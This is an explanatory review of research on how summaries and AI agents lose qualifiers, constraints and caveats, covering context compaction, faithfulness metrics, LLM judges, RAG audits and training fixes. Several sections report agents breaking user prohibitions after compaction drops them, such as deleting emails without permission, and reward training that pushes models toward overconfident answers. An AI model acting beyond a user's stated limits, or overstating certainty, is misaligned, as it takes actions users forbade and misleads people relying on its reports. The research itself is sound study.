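Here it is about 6%. The same calculation for the full history gives 63%, so a long history weakens an instruction even without compaction.

### Keeping instructions on a separate list

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to record constraints separately instead of relying on the summarizer to preserve them. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the message contains an instruction that should persist. It also receives the agent's previous message so it can interpret phrases like "do that going forward". If it finds a new constraint, it adds a one-sentence version to a list. After each compaction, the system attaches the list to the summary.

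The list captured 90.3% of the constraints in the chat histories, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the compliant answer between 93% and 96% of the time, up from about 54%. Adding a sentence to Anthropic's compaction prompt asking for every lasting constraint helped much less. On the chat histories, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

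The small model's task is easier than the summarizer's because it reads one short message at a time and only looks for instructions. The list also stays outside the summary, so later compactions cannot degrade it.

But the test probably overstated how well the method works. The inserted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which is more explicit than real users usually are, and the small model was prompted to look for instructions that clearly persist and to discard uncertain cases. The prompt also excludes instructions that concern only the current task, which might well include "don't act until I tell you to". The researchers did not report results for the list on the inbox task or on the 126 natural constraints.

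### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. The agent may not copy the original or use the internet, and it must write its own implementation.

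On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models also compacted far more often, so they produced more of the later summaries, which may explain part of the rise from the first summary to the tenth.

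Scores barely reflected any of this. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, results stayed much the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues point out that these benchmarks have a fixed goal, involve no user and let the agent save its work as files. An agent that has forgotten what it built can read its own code. The code won't remind it of an instruction such as "do not use the internet", but forgetting that instruction need not lower the score, because the tests check only whether the program works. But on another benchmark, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

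For a setting with real users, the researchers took 44 recorded coding sessions and had a model extract 269 constraints that still applied when compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81% of them. The losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

A second judge from another company measured an overall loss of 24.5%, compared with 19% for the first, but descriptions of what to build survived best under both.

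The 81% is far above Wang and colleagues' 17%. Their inserted constraints were unrelated to the surrounding work and usually appeared only once, while many of the constraints in the coding sessions described the product itself. The summarizing models also differed. The figures from real sessions are the better guide for someone using a commercial coding agent, but even in those sessions more than a third of prohibitions and working instructions disappeared.

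There is weaker evidence that the losses led to more broken rules. After a ProgramBench summary dropped a rule, the agent broke it before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), compared with 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary kept it. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Chance could explain either difference. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, so omissions from a summary cannot have caused them. The inbox test showed a larger effect, perhaps because deleting emails was the obvious next step once the instruction was lost.

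### Prohibitions and caveats

A summary can lose a prohibition in an instruction the same way it loses a caveat in a source. "Suggest which emails to delete" reads as complete without "don't act until I tell you to", just as the blood pressure result reads as complete without the kidney exclusion. In both cases, a model can drop the limiting sentence and nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. The decision test for medical omissions also applies here, so dropping the sentence was an error if restoring it would change what the agent does next.

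Caveats and instructions differ, though, in how they need to be checked and updated. A caveat describes the evidence, so a checker can test whether the source entails what the summary claims. An instruction is neither true nor false, so the checker has to establish whether it still applies. The trial of drug A will always have excluded patients with kidney disease, but Yue could have lifted the ban on deleting emails at any time, and a summary that still contained it would then have been wrong. Wang and colleagues' list can go out of date in the same way because, as they describe it, the small model adds new constraints and skips duplicates but has no step for removing a constraint that the user has withdrawn.

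## Measuring the loss

Checking thousands of summaries against their sources by hand is too slow, so researchers use automatic tools to find lost qualifiers. Each tool misses some kinds of loss. The table shows which of five tools should, in principle, detect the loss in each faulty summary of the drug A report.

| Instrument | Lost hedge | Lost scope restriction | Lost caveat | Reversed negation |
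|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge word list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Certainty classifier | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Entailment checker | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Checklist drawn from the source | If listed | If listed | If listed | If listed |
| Pairwise certainty judge | Yes | No | No | No |

### Hedge lists and certainty scores

The simplest method is to count hedge words in the source and in the summary. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of 12 entries, including "might", "probably" and "unclear", and ignores any hedge that has a negation in the three words before it. A program with this list would detect "may have lowered" becoming "lowered", but it would miss the loss of "suggests", which is not on the list. It would also wrongly skip the "may" in "Drug A did not help but may have lowered pressure" because of the "not".

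A longer list would not solve the problem, because hedge counts correlate only moderately with rated certainty and phrases like "further research is necessary" contain no hedge word. In 2021, Pei and Jurgens used the frequency of each hedge word to predict the certainty of new sentences, and the predictions had a correlation of −0.02 with human ratings. A model that used every word in the sentence reached 0.55, and a fine-tuned language model reached 0.63.

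A certainty classifier is a model fine-tuned to score how certain a text sounds. It scores each text separately, so a researcher can subtract the source's score from the summary's. Belem and colleagues tested such classifiers on scientific findings that language models had edited to sound slightly more or less certain. The classifiers detected the drops in certainty but mostly missed the increases. One classifier's median score change was −1.03 for the weakened findings and 0.04 for the strengthened ones, on a scale from −2 to 2.

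Another classifier's scores left little room to measure an increase in certainty. It gave a sentence with the verb "suggested" a certainty of 0.997 out of 1, so changing the verb to "strongly support" could raise the score only to 0.999. This is a serious weakness for measuring summaries, because most models inflate certainty more often than they deflate it. Scores from 0 to 1 given by a small GPT model had the same weakness.

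### Entailment and scope

An entailment checker tests whether the source supports each sentence of the summary. "Drug A may have lowered systolic pressure" does not entail "Drug A lowered systolic pressure", because the first can be true when the second is false. A good checker should therefore flag a summary that drops "may".

Language models may not check such sentences well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "might" and "probably". Most were biased towards answering "yes" or "no", whatever the inference. A checker biased towards "yes" would accept summaries that had lost a hedge, while one biased towards "no" would reject faithful summaries.

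Even a perfect checker would pass the summary that omits the kidney exclusion, because the source entails every sentence that remains.

Scope restrictions are more complicated, because removing one can make a claim weaker or stronger. It depends on the claim's quantifier and on any negation:

| Source | Without the restriction | Does the source entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some adults with mild hypertension improved. | Some adults improved. | Yes |
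| Every adult with mild hypertension improved. | Every adult improved. | No |
| No adult with mild hypertension had a stroke. | No adult had a stroke. | No |
| Not every adult with mild hypertension improved. | Not every adult improved. | Yes |
| Most adults with mild hypertension improved. | Most adults improved. | No |

Let A be the adults with mild hypertension and B all adults, so that A ⊆ B. Then

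some A improved ⇒ some B improved,

every B improved ⇒ every A improved.

Logicians call the position after "some" upward entailing because a larger group can replace a smaller one there. The positions after "every" and "no" are downward entailing, so only a smaller group can replace a larger one. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) classifies "most" as neither. *HELP* (2019) explains that negation reverses the direction, so "not every" behaves like "some". *NeuralLog* (2021), a program for checking entailment, applies this by deleting modifiers in upward positions and inserting them in downward ones.

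The same logic applies to the length of a trial. "Drug A lowered systolic pressure over 12 weeks" entails "Drug A lowered systolic pressure", but "Drug A did not reduce strokes over 12 weeks" does not entail "Drug A did not reduce strokes". A strict checker should therefore accept a summary that drops "over 12 weeks" from the positive result and reject one that drops it from the negative result. A reader of the shortened positive result could still assume the benefit lasts for years, and the overgeneralization score described earlier would not flag the sentence either, because it is in the past tense.

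### Stress tests of faithfulness metrics

Faithfulness metrics can give a summary a lower score when its wording changes but its meaning does not. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) edited summaries in ways that should not affect their scores. One edit replaced "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" with "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought". MiniCheck and UniEval, two models trained to evaluate text, often gave lower scores to such rewordings.

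*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics by making seven kinds of meaning-preserving edits to summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. MiniCheck's scores were stable under most edits but less stable when a statement was reworded as an equivalent negation, especially in the legal texts. UniEval's scores were also less stable under these negations, in all three collections.

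These false alarms suggest that some metrics' scores depend on the wording of a negation as well as its meaning. They do not show how often a metric makes the opposite error, missing a "not" that a summarizer has dropped.

Scores can also rise without the summary becoming more accurate. Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores of several metrics by adding sentences with no content to a summary. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge consistency, was less affected but sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source agreed with common knowledge, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted it, as a trial finding no benefit from a widely trusted drug would.

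Long documents add another problem. To fit a metric's input limit, Mujahid and colleagues retrieved the K source passages most similar to each summary sentence s and kept the best score:

score(s) = max M(s, dₖ), over the passages d₁ to d_K,

where M is the metric. One supporting passage is therefore enough for a high score, even if another passage limits the claim. "Drug A was effective" could pass because of a sentence in the abstract, although the limitations section describes serious weaknesses. The checker would then have the same blind spot as a RAG system that retrieves a claim without its caveat.

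### Looking for what is missing

To detect omissions, an evaluator has to start from the source and calculate

coverage = relevant source facts in the summary ÷ all relevant source facts.

The constraint-retention rates for AI agents are coverage figures of this kind. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured both coverage and the share of claims that were correct, using racing data with a complete list of relevant facts. Grok-4.3 had the highest share of correct claims, 89%, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on the combined score.

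Most documents have no such list, so developers often ask an LLM judge whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They checked clinical notes against the consultation transcripts, then removed one fact from some and added or altered a fact in others. The table shows how often each judge scored the flawed note below the original, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50.

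| Judge | Added or altered fact | Removed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness judge from a commercial evaluation system | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| G-Eval, which scores general qualities | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Best of eight simple prompt designs | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Checklist of about 25 items from the transcript | 0.74 | 0.65 |

In practice, a judge has no original note for comparison. Without one, the best simple design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so a warning barely indicated whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues explain that an added fact gives the judge a sentence to check, while an omission does not.

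A checklist can direct a judge to particular details, but only if its questions are specific. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) compared several checklist methods with a single plain prompt for judging faithfulness. On answers from RAG systems in four languages, the plain prompt reached a balanced accuracy, which weights faithful and unfaithful cases equally, of 76.7%. Two existing checklist methods reached 77.5% and 78.1%, and the paper's own method reached 81.6% after training on English examples. That method's questions cover general qualities such as accuracy and attribution, but a question such as "Does the summary say that the trial excluded patients with kidney disease?" has to come from the document.

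Fox and colleagues found that specific lists helped much more with omissions. One method extracted about 62 facts from each transcript and checked every one. It scored 0.82 on removed facts, but it also flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no normal note includes everything said in a consultation. A more selective version graded the facts by importance and flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt telling the model to list and check the facts itself led to flags on 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones.

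The better of these methods still missed almost two thirds of the flawed notes. Both did badly when a note had stated a fact twice and lost only one mention. The simple judges might do better with reasoning, which the researchers had switched off. One design, run on a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off, flagged about 20% of the flawed notes and less than 4% of the complete ones.

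Deciding which facts matter is also hard. Without guidance, two leading models barely agreed on how important each detail was (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With written criteria, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66. An evaluation that uses the decision test for omissions will need similar criteria, because "important" is too vague an instruction.

Comparing a summary with one written by a person avoids the need for a list of qualifiers, but the human version may have lost them too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets, and every one differed from its transcript in some way that mattered. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A metric that used this note as the standard would penalize a summary for keeping "I think".

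Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for an omission by changing the source. They replace one fact with a plausible alternative and calculate

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′),

where X is the source, X′ is the altered source, and ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token of the summary S. Suppose X′ says that the drug A trial excluded patients with liver disease. A summary that mentions the kidney exclusion should become much less probable, while one that omits it should hardly change.

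The method was tested on 80 facts from meeting transcripts, 24 of them qualifications. It ranked a summary with an omission as more suspect than a complete one 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best entailment-based method. However, harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities, and correcting for this lowered the method's success rate to between 59% and 62%. Someone also has to choose the fact in advance.

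### Comparing two texts for certainty

A pairwise judge reads the source and the rewrite together, so it can detect changes that scoring each text separately would miss. Belem and colleagues used such a judge to measure certainty distortion, giving it the two texts unlabelled and in both orders.

In an early trial with 100 pairs of each kind, the judge recognized 99 of the weakened findings and 91 of the strengthened ones. It also reported a change in 13 of the pairs meant to be equally certain, and gave inconsistent answers for another 25 when the order was reversed. The final version used a finer scale and worked examples, but the judge's answers for the two orders still conflicted for 7% to 13% of the scientific paraphrases and 10% to 18% of the news rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them. When the researchers gave conflicting cases to a stronger model, it called half of them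 ties and could not settle another third.

To validate the judge, the researchers asked adults with university degrees to compare 240 pairs of texts, also unlabelled and in random order. After quality checks, 129 annotators remained. Each had rated 20 pairs, which gave about 11 ratings per pair. The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. τ is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

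The average person scored 0.34 for agreement with the consensus, and the judge scored 0.47. Ignoring ties, the judge ordered a pair of items the same way as the consensus about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the average person. The judge can do better than an individual because one person's ratings are noisy and averaging cancels much of that noise. This makes it a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but 0.47 is still far from full agreement with the consensus. The human study used only scientific findings, so the judge's radiology results have weaker support.

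### When people disagree

The annotators often disagreed with one another. Belem and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Agreement was about 0.25, so the annotators disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by chance. Pei and Jurgens's annotators reached 0.67 when rating single sentences, but they had an hour of training and several rounds of practice and discussion. Agreement also depends on the size of the change. When three researchers in Belem's group labelled 150 of the edited findings, agreement was about 0.74 where the edit had changed the certainty and 0.22 where it was supposed to leave it unchanged.

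Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings if people interpret the instructions differently. For example, one reader may think "could" is weaker than "may", while another sees no difference.

A target score has to allow for the judge's errors. Suppose a hospital requires a summarizer to preserve certainty in 95% of sentences. If the judge reports a change in 13% of pairs that are equally certain, a perfect summarizer would fail. The hospital could instead have careful writers rewrite the same sentences, run the same judge on their versions, and require the summarizer to score at least as well. It could also count only clear changes, since people agree more about those.

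*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that LLM judges match the most common human label more closely when people agree. Even when all five annotators gave the same label, the judge scored 0.93 on a yes-or-no rating but only 0.63 on a graded scale. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a summary has turned a possibility into a fact, should therefore be easier to measure than degrees of certainty.

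High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee accuracy either. For *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), three annotators checked each sentence of 96 story summaries written by language models. Their agreement was 0.85, but they missed errors that the researchers found by other methods. The choice of annotators also changed the results. In an earlier round, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers from Upwork 64%, and the researchers themselves 45%.

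Many faithfulness benchmarks ask people for a single verdict on a whole summary. In theory, one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful, so the verdict should depend on the worst sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the scores with human verdicts in four benchmarks. In two benchmarks, the human verdicts followed the average sentence score more closely than the lowest one, whichever model did the scoring. In the other two, this held for three of the five models.

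The researchers also reviewed summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. They confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences they examined were real errors. The drug A summary that says "It reduced strokes" has two correct sentences and one false one, so its average sentence score is 0.67 and its minimum is 0. An annotator who judges by overall impression might well pass it. A metric that scores well by matching such verdicts may also pass summaries that contain a false sentence.

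### Auditing each stage of a RAG system

A score for the final answer does not show where a qualifier disappeared. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the stage that caused them. In one example, a chunk boundary cut off the sentence describing a company's online booking platform, and the system replied that the platform was not specified. In another, the writing model caused the error by turning missing information into a negation. The retrieved text had no information about whether a company had raised money in December 2018, but the model wrote that it had not.

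Errors at one stage often cause others later, so an audit should look for the first stage at which each qualifier is missing. It can proceed in four steps:

1. Choose questions and mark the qualifiers in the source that a good answer should include.
2. Check whether each qualifier is intact in the index.
3. Check whether it is in the passages that the system gives to the writing model.
4. Check whether it is in the answer.

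If the index stores the original wording, an ordinary text search can handle the second and third steps. Only the fourth step needs a person or an LLM judge, and the judge can answer a specific question about each qualifier instead of looking for omissions in general. If a qualifier is in the answer but not in the retrieved passages, the model supplied it from memory or by guessing, so the auditor should count it separately.

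The overall survival rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

P(in answer) = P(in index) × P(retrieved, if in index) × P(in answer, if retrieved).

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) splits citation recall the same way, into a retrieval part and a writing part, to find where an AI research agent loses sources.

The following numbers are invented. Each percentage is the share that survived from the previous column.

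| Qualifier | Marked | In index | Retrieved | In answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats | 200 | 180 (90%) | 72 (40%) | 54 (75%) |
| Hedges | 200 | 200 (100%) | 180 (90%) | 90 (50%) |

Of the caveats, 27% reach the answer (0.90 × 0.40 × 0.75). If the writing model kept every caveat it received, the number in the answers would rise from 54 to 72. Perfect retrieval would raise it to 135 and a perfect index only to 60, so the developer should repair retrieval first. For the hedges, which are usually in the same sentence as the claim, perfect writing would save 180 and perfect retrieval only 100, so the developer should repair the writing model first.

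Combining the two rows would hide this. Of all 400 qualifiers, 95% are in the index, 66% of those are retrieved, and 57% of the retrieved ones reach the answer. The combined rates make writing look like the weakest stage, although most of the lost caveats never reached the writing model.

The calculation assumes that repairing one stage leaves the others unchanged. Retrieving more passages makes the prompt longer, which could cause the model to drop more of the caveats it receives. If the share it keeps fell from 75% to 50%, perfect retrieval would preserve 90 caveats instead of 135. That is still more than the 72 that perfect writing could preserve, but the developer would need to repeat the audit after the repair to measure the actual rate.

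## Training: why models drop qualifiers and how to teach them not to

If an audit shows that the writing model received a qualifier and dropped it, one remedy is to retrain the model. A model normally picks each word partly at random, but when Belem and colleagues made it always choose the most probable word, it distorted certainty more often, mostly by inflating it. The bias is therefore in the probabilities the model learned, not in the random choice of words. It could come from the model's own estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, the habits of the genres in its training data, later training that rewards confident answers, or a combination of these.

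### Belief in the claim

Belem and colleagues used the science findings to test whether a model states a claim more firmly than the source does when it has learned from its training data that the claim is true, and less firmly when it has learned that the claim is false. They elicited each model's stance on a finding and how certain it was, combined the two into one score, and compared that score with how much more or less firmly the model's rewrite stated the finding. If models behaved this way, the correlation would be clearly positive, but Kendall's τ was about −0.1.

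Belief alone therefore doesn't explain the distortion, unless the models reported their beliefs inaccurately. They may have, because Liu and Cohan tested 13 models and found that the internal confidence behind a given hedging phrase varied from task to task.

### Habits of genre

Science journalists favour confident, attention-grabbing wording, while academics routinely hedge and radiologists have established phrases for degrees of doubt. If models reproduce these conventions, they should inflate certainty more in news rewrites than in paraphrases, and should preserve most hedges in radiology reports. The results of Belem and colleagues fit both predictions. By the same logic, a model that paraphrases an academic finding should preserve its certainty, but the five models often changed it, perhaps partly because they were instructed to avoid copying phrases.

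Imitation of expert writers also doesn't explain overgeneralization well, because the specialists in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee kept close to their sources. However, specialists write only a small part of the science writing that models are trained on. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included news and press releases.

### Rewards for confident answers

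Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly. If this last stage causes the bias, confident wording should become more common after it, and reward models should give hedged answers lower scores.

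Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found evidence of both. They first compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, two older models, from different stages of training. When answering questions, the base and fine-tuned versions expressed doubt more often than certainty. The versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often.

The researchers also gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that began in different ways. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt such as "I think it's" −1.86. The replies they describe consisted only of the opening, so the scores reflect only the wording and may differ from scores for complete answers.

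The bias in the preference data behind that reward model was much smaller. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The annotators therefore did not reward emphatic confidence, and Zhou and colleagues describe the bias as one against uncertainty.

Rewarding plain statements, which contain neither a hedge nor an expression of certainty, has much the same effect as rewarding certainty. In a test, 25 people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. Deleting "may" from a summary produces this kind of plain statement.

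*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar bias when confidence is given as a score. Reward models favoured answers with high confidence scores, regardless of quality. The paper tests two corrections. One adds confidence scores to the reward model's training examples, and the other adjusts each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both brought the chatbot's stated confidence closer to its accuracy without much loss of performance.

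Models can also learn overconfidence without any human preferences. Suppose an automatic grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a method that adds a Brier score to this reward. The Brier score is

(p − y)²,

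where p is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence costs 0.90 points, and one given with 20% confidence costs 0.04.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) cites theoretical work that also links right-or-wrong scoring to confident errors. It adds that developers of leading reasoning models do not document their reward functions, which makes it hard to trace the bias in any particular product.

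### Why answers are weak evidence about summaries

In all these experiments the models answered questions, so any doubt they expressed was about their own answers, whereas a summary has to pass on the doubt expressed in its source. Preference training might teach a model to leave out doubts about its own answers without changing how it reports doubts in a source. Or it might teach the model to avoid words like "may" in general, which would affect both.

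The existing data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. One of the four preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues analysed contains comparisons of summaries, but they report figures only for all four combined. Belem and colleagues tested rewriting, but only with already instruction-trained models, and they say that the cause remains open. In the missing experiment, the same model would rewrite the same hedged sentences before and after preference training, and a judge would compare the changes in certainty.

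The closest evidence comes from *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026), which used models trained on general human preferences as a baseline for summarizing Reddit posts. After this training, a 100-point score for factual support fell by 11.8 points for BART, a small summarization model from 2020, by 8.1 for GPT-J and by 1.2 for Llama 3.2. Preference training can therefore make summaries less faithful, though the score hardly changed for the newest of the three models. The score covers every kind of unsupported content, so it doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, came from lost hedges.

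### Caution that depends on the request

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models warn that a correlation does not prove a cause. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. In one, the time to write reports had fallen by 40%, but the company had improved its workflow at the same time. One version of each scenario asked for an academic examination of the data, and the other asked for management advice, usually in a form the user could present at a meeting.

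Four models answered each version ten times, for a total of 480 answers. An LLM judge scored them from 0 to 3. An answer passed if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation, such as the improved workflow. A vague reservation such as "please consider carefully" scored 1. In a second experiment, Okumura followed the advice with one more message: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

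| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | Advice after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the passes in the advice column came from one scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" There, 34 of 40 answers passed, compared with 1 of 200 across the other five scenarios, whose wording assumed that the company would act. Okumura noticed this difference only after seeing the answers, and with only one such scenario, the effect of the wording cannot be separated from that of the subject.

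Claude Opus 4.7's average score implies that at least two thirds of its failing answers contained a vague reservation, but most of Gemini's contained none.

The prompts partly explain the gap between the two kinds of request. The academic version told the models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the follow-up used the same phrase. The experiment therefore shows that models can give the warning when asked about causes but seldom give it when asked for a plan. The scoring was also only partly checked. Claude Opus 4.7 judged every answer, including its own. Okumura also rated 50 answers, all of them advice from Claude Opus 4.7, and agreed with the model's scores on 90% of them.

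Okumura suggests that training for helpfulness suppresses caution, but did not compare models before and after such training. The task also differs from summarizing, because the models had to supply a caveat rather than preserve one from the prompt. Still, the result gives some hope for retraining, because if a model already has the ability, training only has to change when it uses it.

### Training on good examples

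The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects hedged source texts, obtains several rewrites of each, and keeps only those that people or a pairwise judge consider as certain as the source. The model then learns to make each word of the kept rewrites more probable, by reducing the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ),

where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gives to word t, based on the source and the words before it. Belem and colleagues propose training on rewrites of this kind but did not test it.

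The sum weights every word equally. "May" is only one word in a thirty-word summary, so a model can fit the examples well and still predict that word poorly.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, address a similar problem by marking the exact words that are wrong. Four small models summarized news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every passage that was inconsistent with the source. This gave about 112,000 training summaries. The most stable of the three training methods, unlikelihood training, treats faithful summaries as usual but adds

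−log(1 − p(xₜ))

for each marked word, so the loss grows as the model makes that word more probable. Another method trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and one on unfaithful ones, then adds the first set of changes to the original model's weights and subtracts the second. The remaining method simply reverses the ordinary loss for the marked words. It helped only when those words had a very small weight, and with larger weights the model stopped writing coherent text.

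Annotators could mark the wrong words in a summary that drops a hedge or negation. For example, if the source says "may have lowered" and the summary says "lowered", an annotator can mark "lowered". This cannot work for a missing caveat, because a summary that only omits a study's exclusion of patients with kidney disease contains no wrong word to mark.

### Training on preference pairs

A preference pair shows the model a better and a worse summary of the same source, so it can cover omissions too. For the drug A report, a pair might be:

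| | Summary |
|---|---|
| Preferred | Drug A may have lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks in 212 adults with mild hypertension. It did not reduce strokes. The trial excluded patients with kidney disease. |
| Rejected | Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks in 212 adults with mild hypertension. It did not reduce strokes. The trial excluded patients with kidney disease. |

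Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, needs no separate reward model. For a source x, a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected summary y⁻, it reduces

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a summary, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the preferred summary gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the drug A pair, the words before "may" are identical, so their contributions cancel and the training acts mainly on the choice between "may have lowered" and "lowered".

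Training requires thousands of these pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes an editing step, used to train question-answering models, that changes the hedges in an answer but keeps the assertion the same. A similar edit could generate rejected summaries in bulk.

In a preference pair for the kidney caveat, the rejected summary should replace the caveat with a harmless detail of about the same length. If it just omits the caveat, it will also be shorter, and the model may learn to prefer longer summaries.

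### What the experiments achieved

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made their rejected summaries by adding errors to good ones. They replaced names and other specific details with false ones, then rewrote some sentences to include unsupported information. Moderate errors worked best. With heavy rewriting alone, the smallest model's share of supported statements was 0.71, compared with 0.77 for light rewriting. Using three rejected summaries for each good one also worked less well than using one.

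Ye and colleagues had the model write both summaries in each training pair, and the two were usually nearly identical. They used two lightweight metrics, one based on similarity and one on entailment, to identify the more faithful summary, and discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics gave different results. Training worked better when the paired summaries were similar. BART's score for news summaries reached 86.6 with nearly identical pairs, compared with 72.0 with very different ones. This supports building pairs that differ by a single qualifier.

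The table shows some of the gains on a scale from 0 to 1. Lakara and colleagues report the share of supported statements, and the other rows use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual support.

| Experiment | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, chat | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.900 | 0.928 |
| Lakara and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Lakara and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 |
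| Ye and colleagues, news | BART | 0.619 | 0.866 |
| Ye and colleagues, news | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.861 | 0.887 |

Models that started out better usually gained less. For the 7B Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning on good summaries also reached 0.96, so the preference pairs added nothing measurable. None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would affect a leading commercial model.

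We can learn even less about qualifiers from these three experiments. Huang and colleagues and Lakara and colleagues measured factual support and did not report hedges, scope restrictions or caveats separately. Ye and colleagues came slightly closer to measuring scope by having ChatGPT count quantifier errors, which mostly became rarer after training. They did not measure hedges or caveats. A summary that omits the kidney exclusion could get full marks in all three experiments.

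### Using a checker as the reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several summaries of a document, a checker scores each one, and training then makes the higher-scoring summaries more probable. No one has to prepare a better and a worse version in advance. But the method can be unstable. When Ye and colleagues used metric scores directly as rewards, the models often lost abilities they already had, unless both the model and the metric were large.

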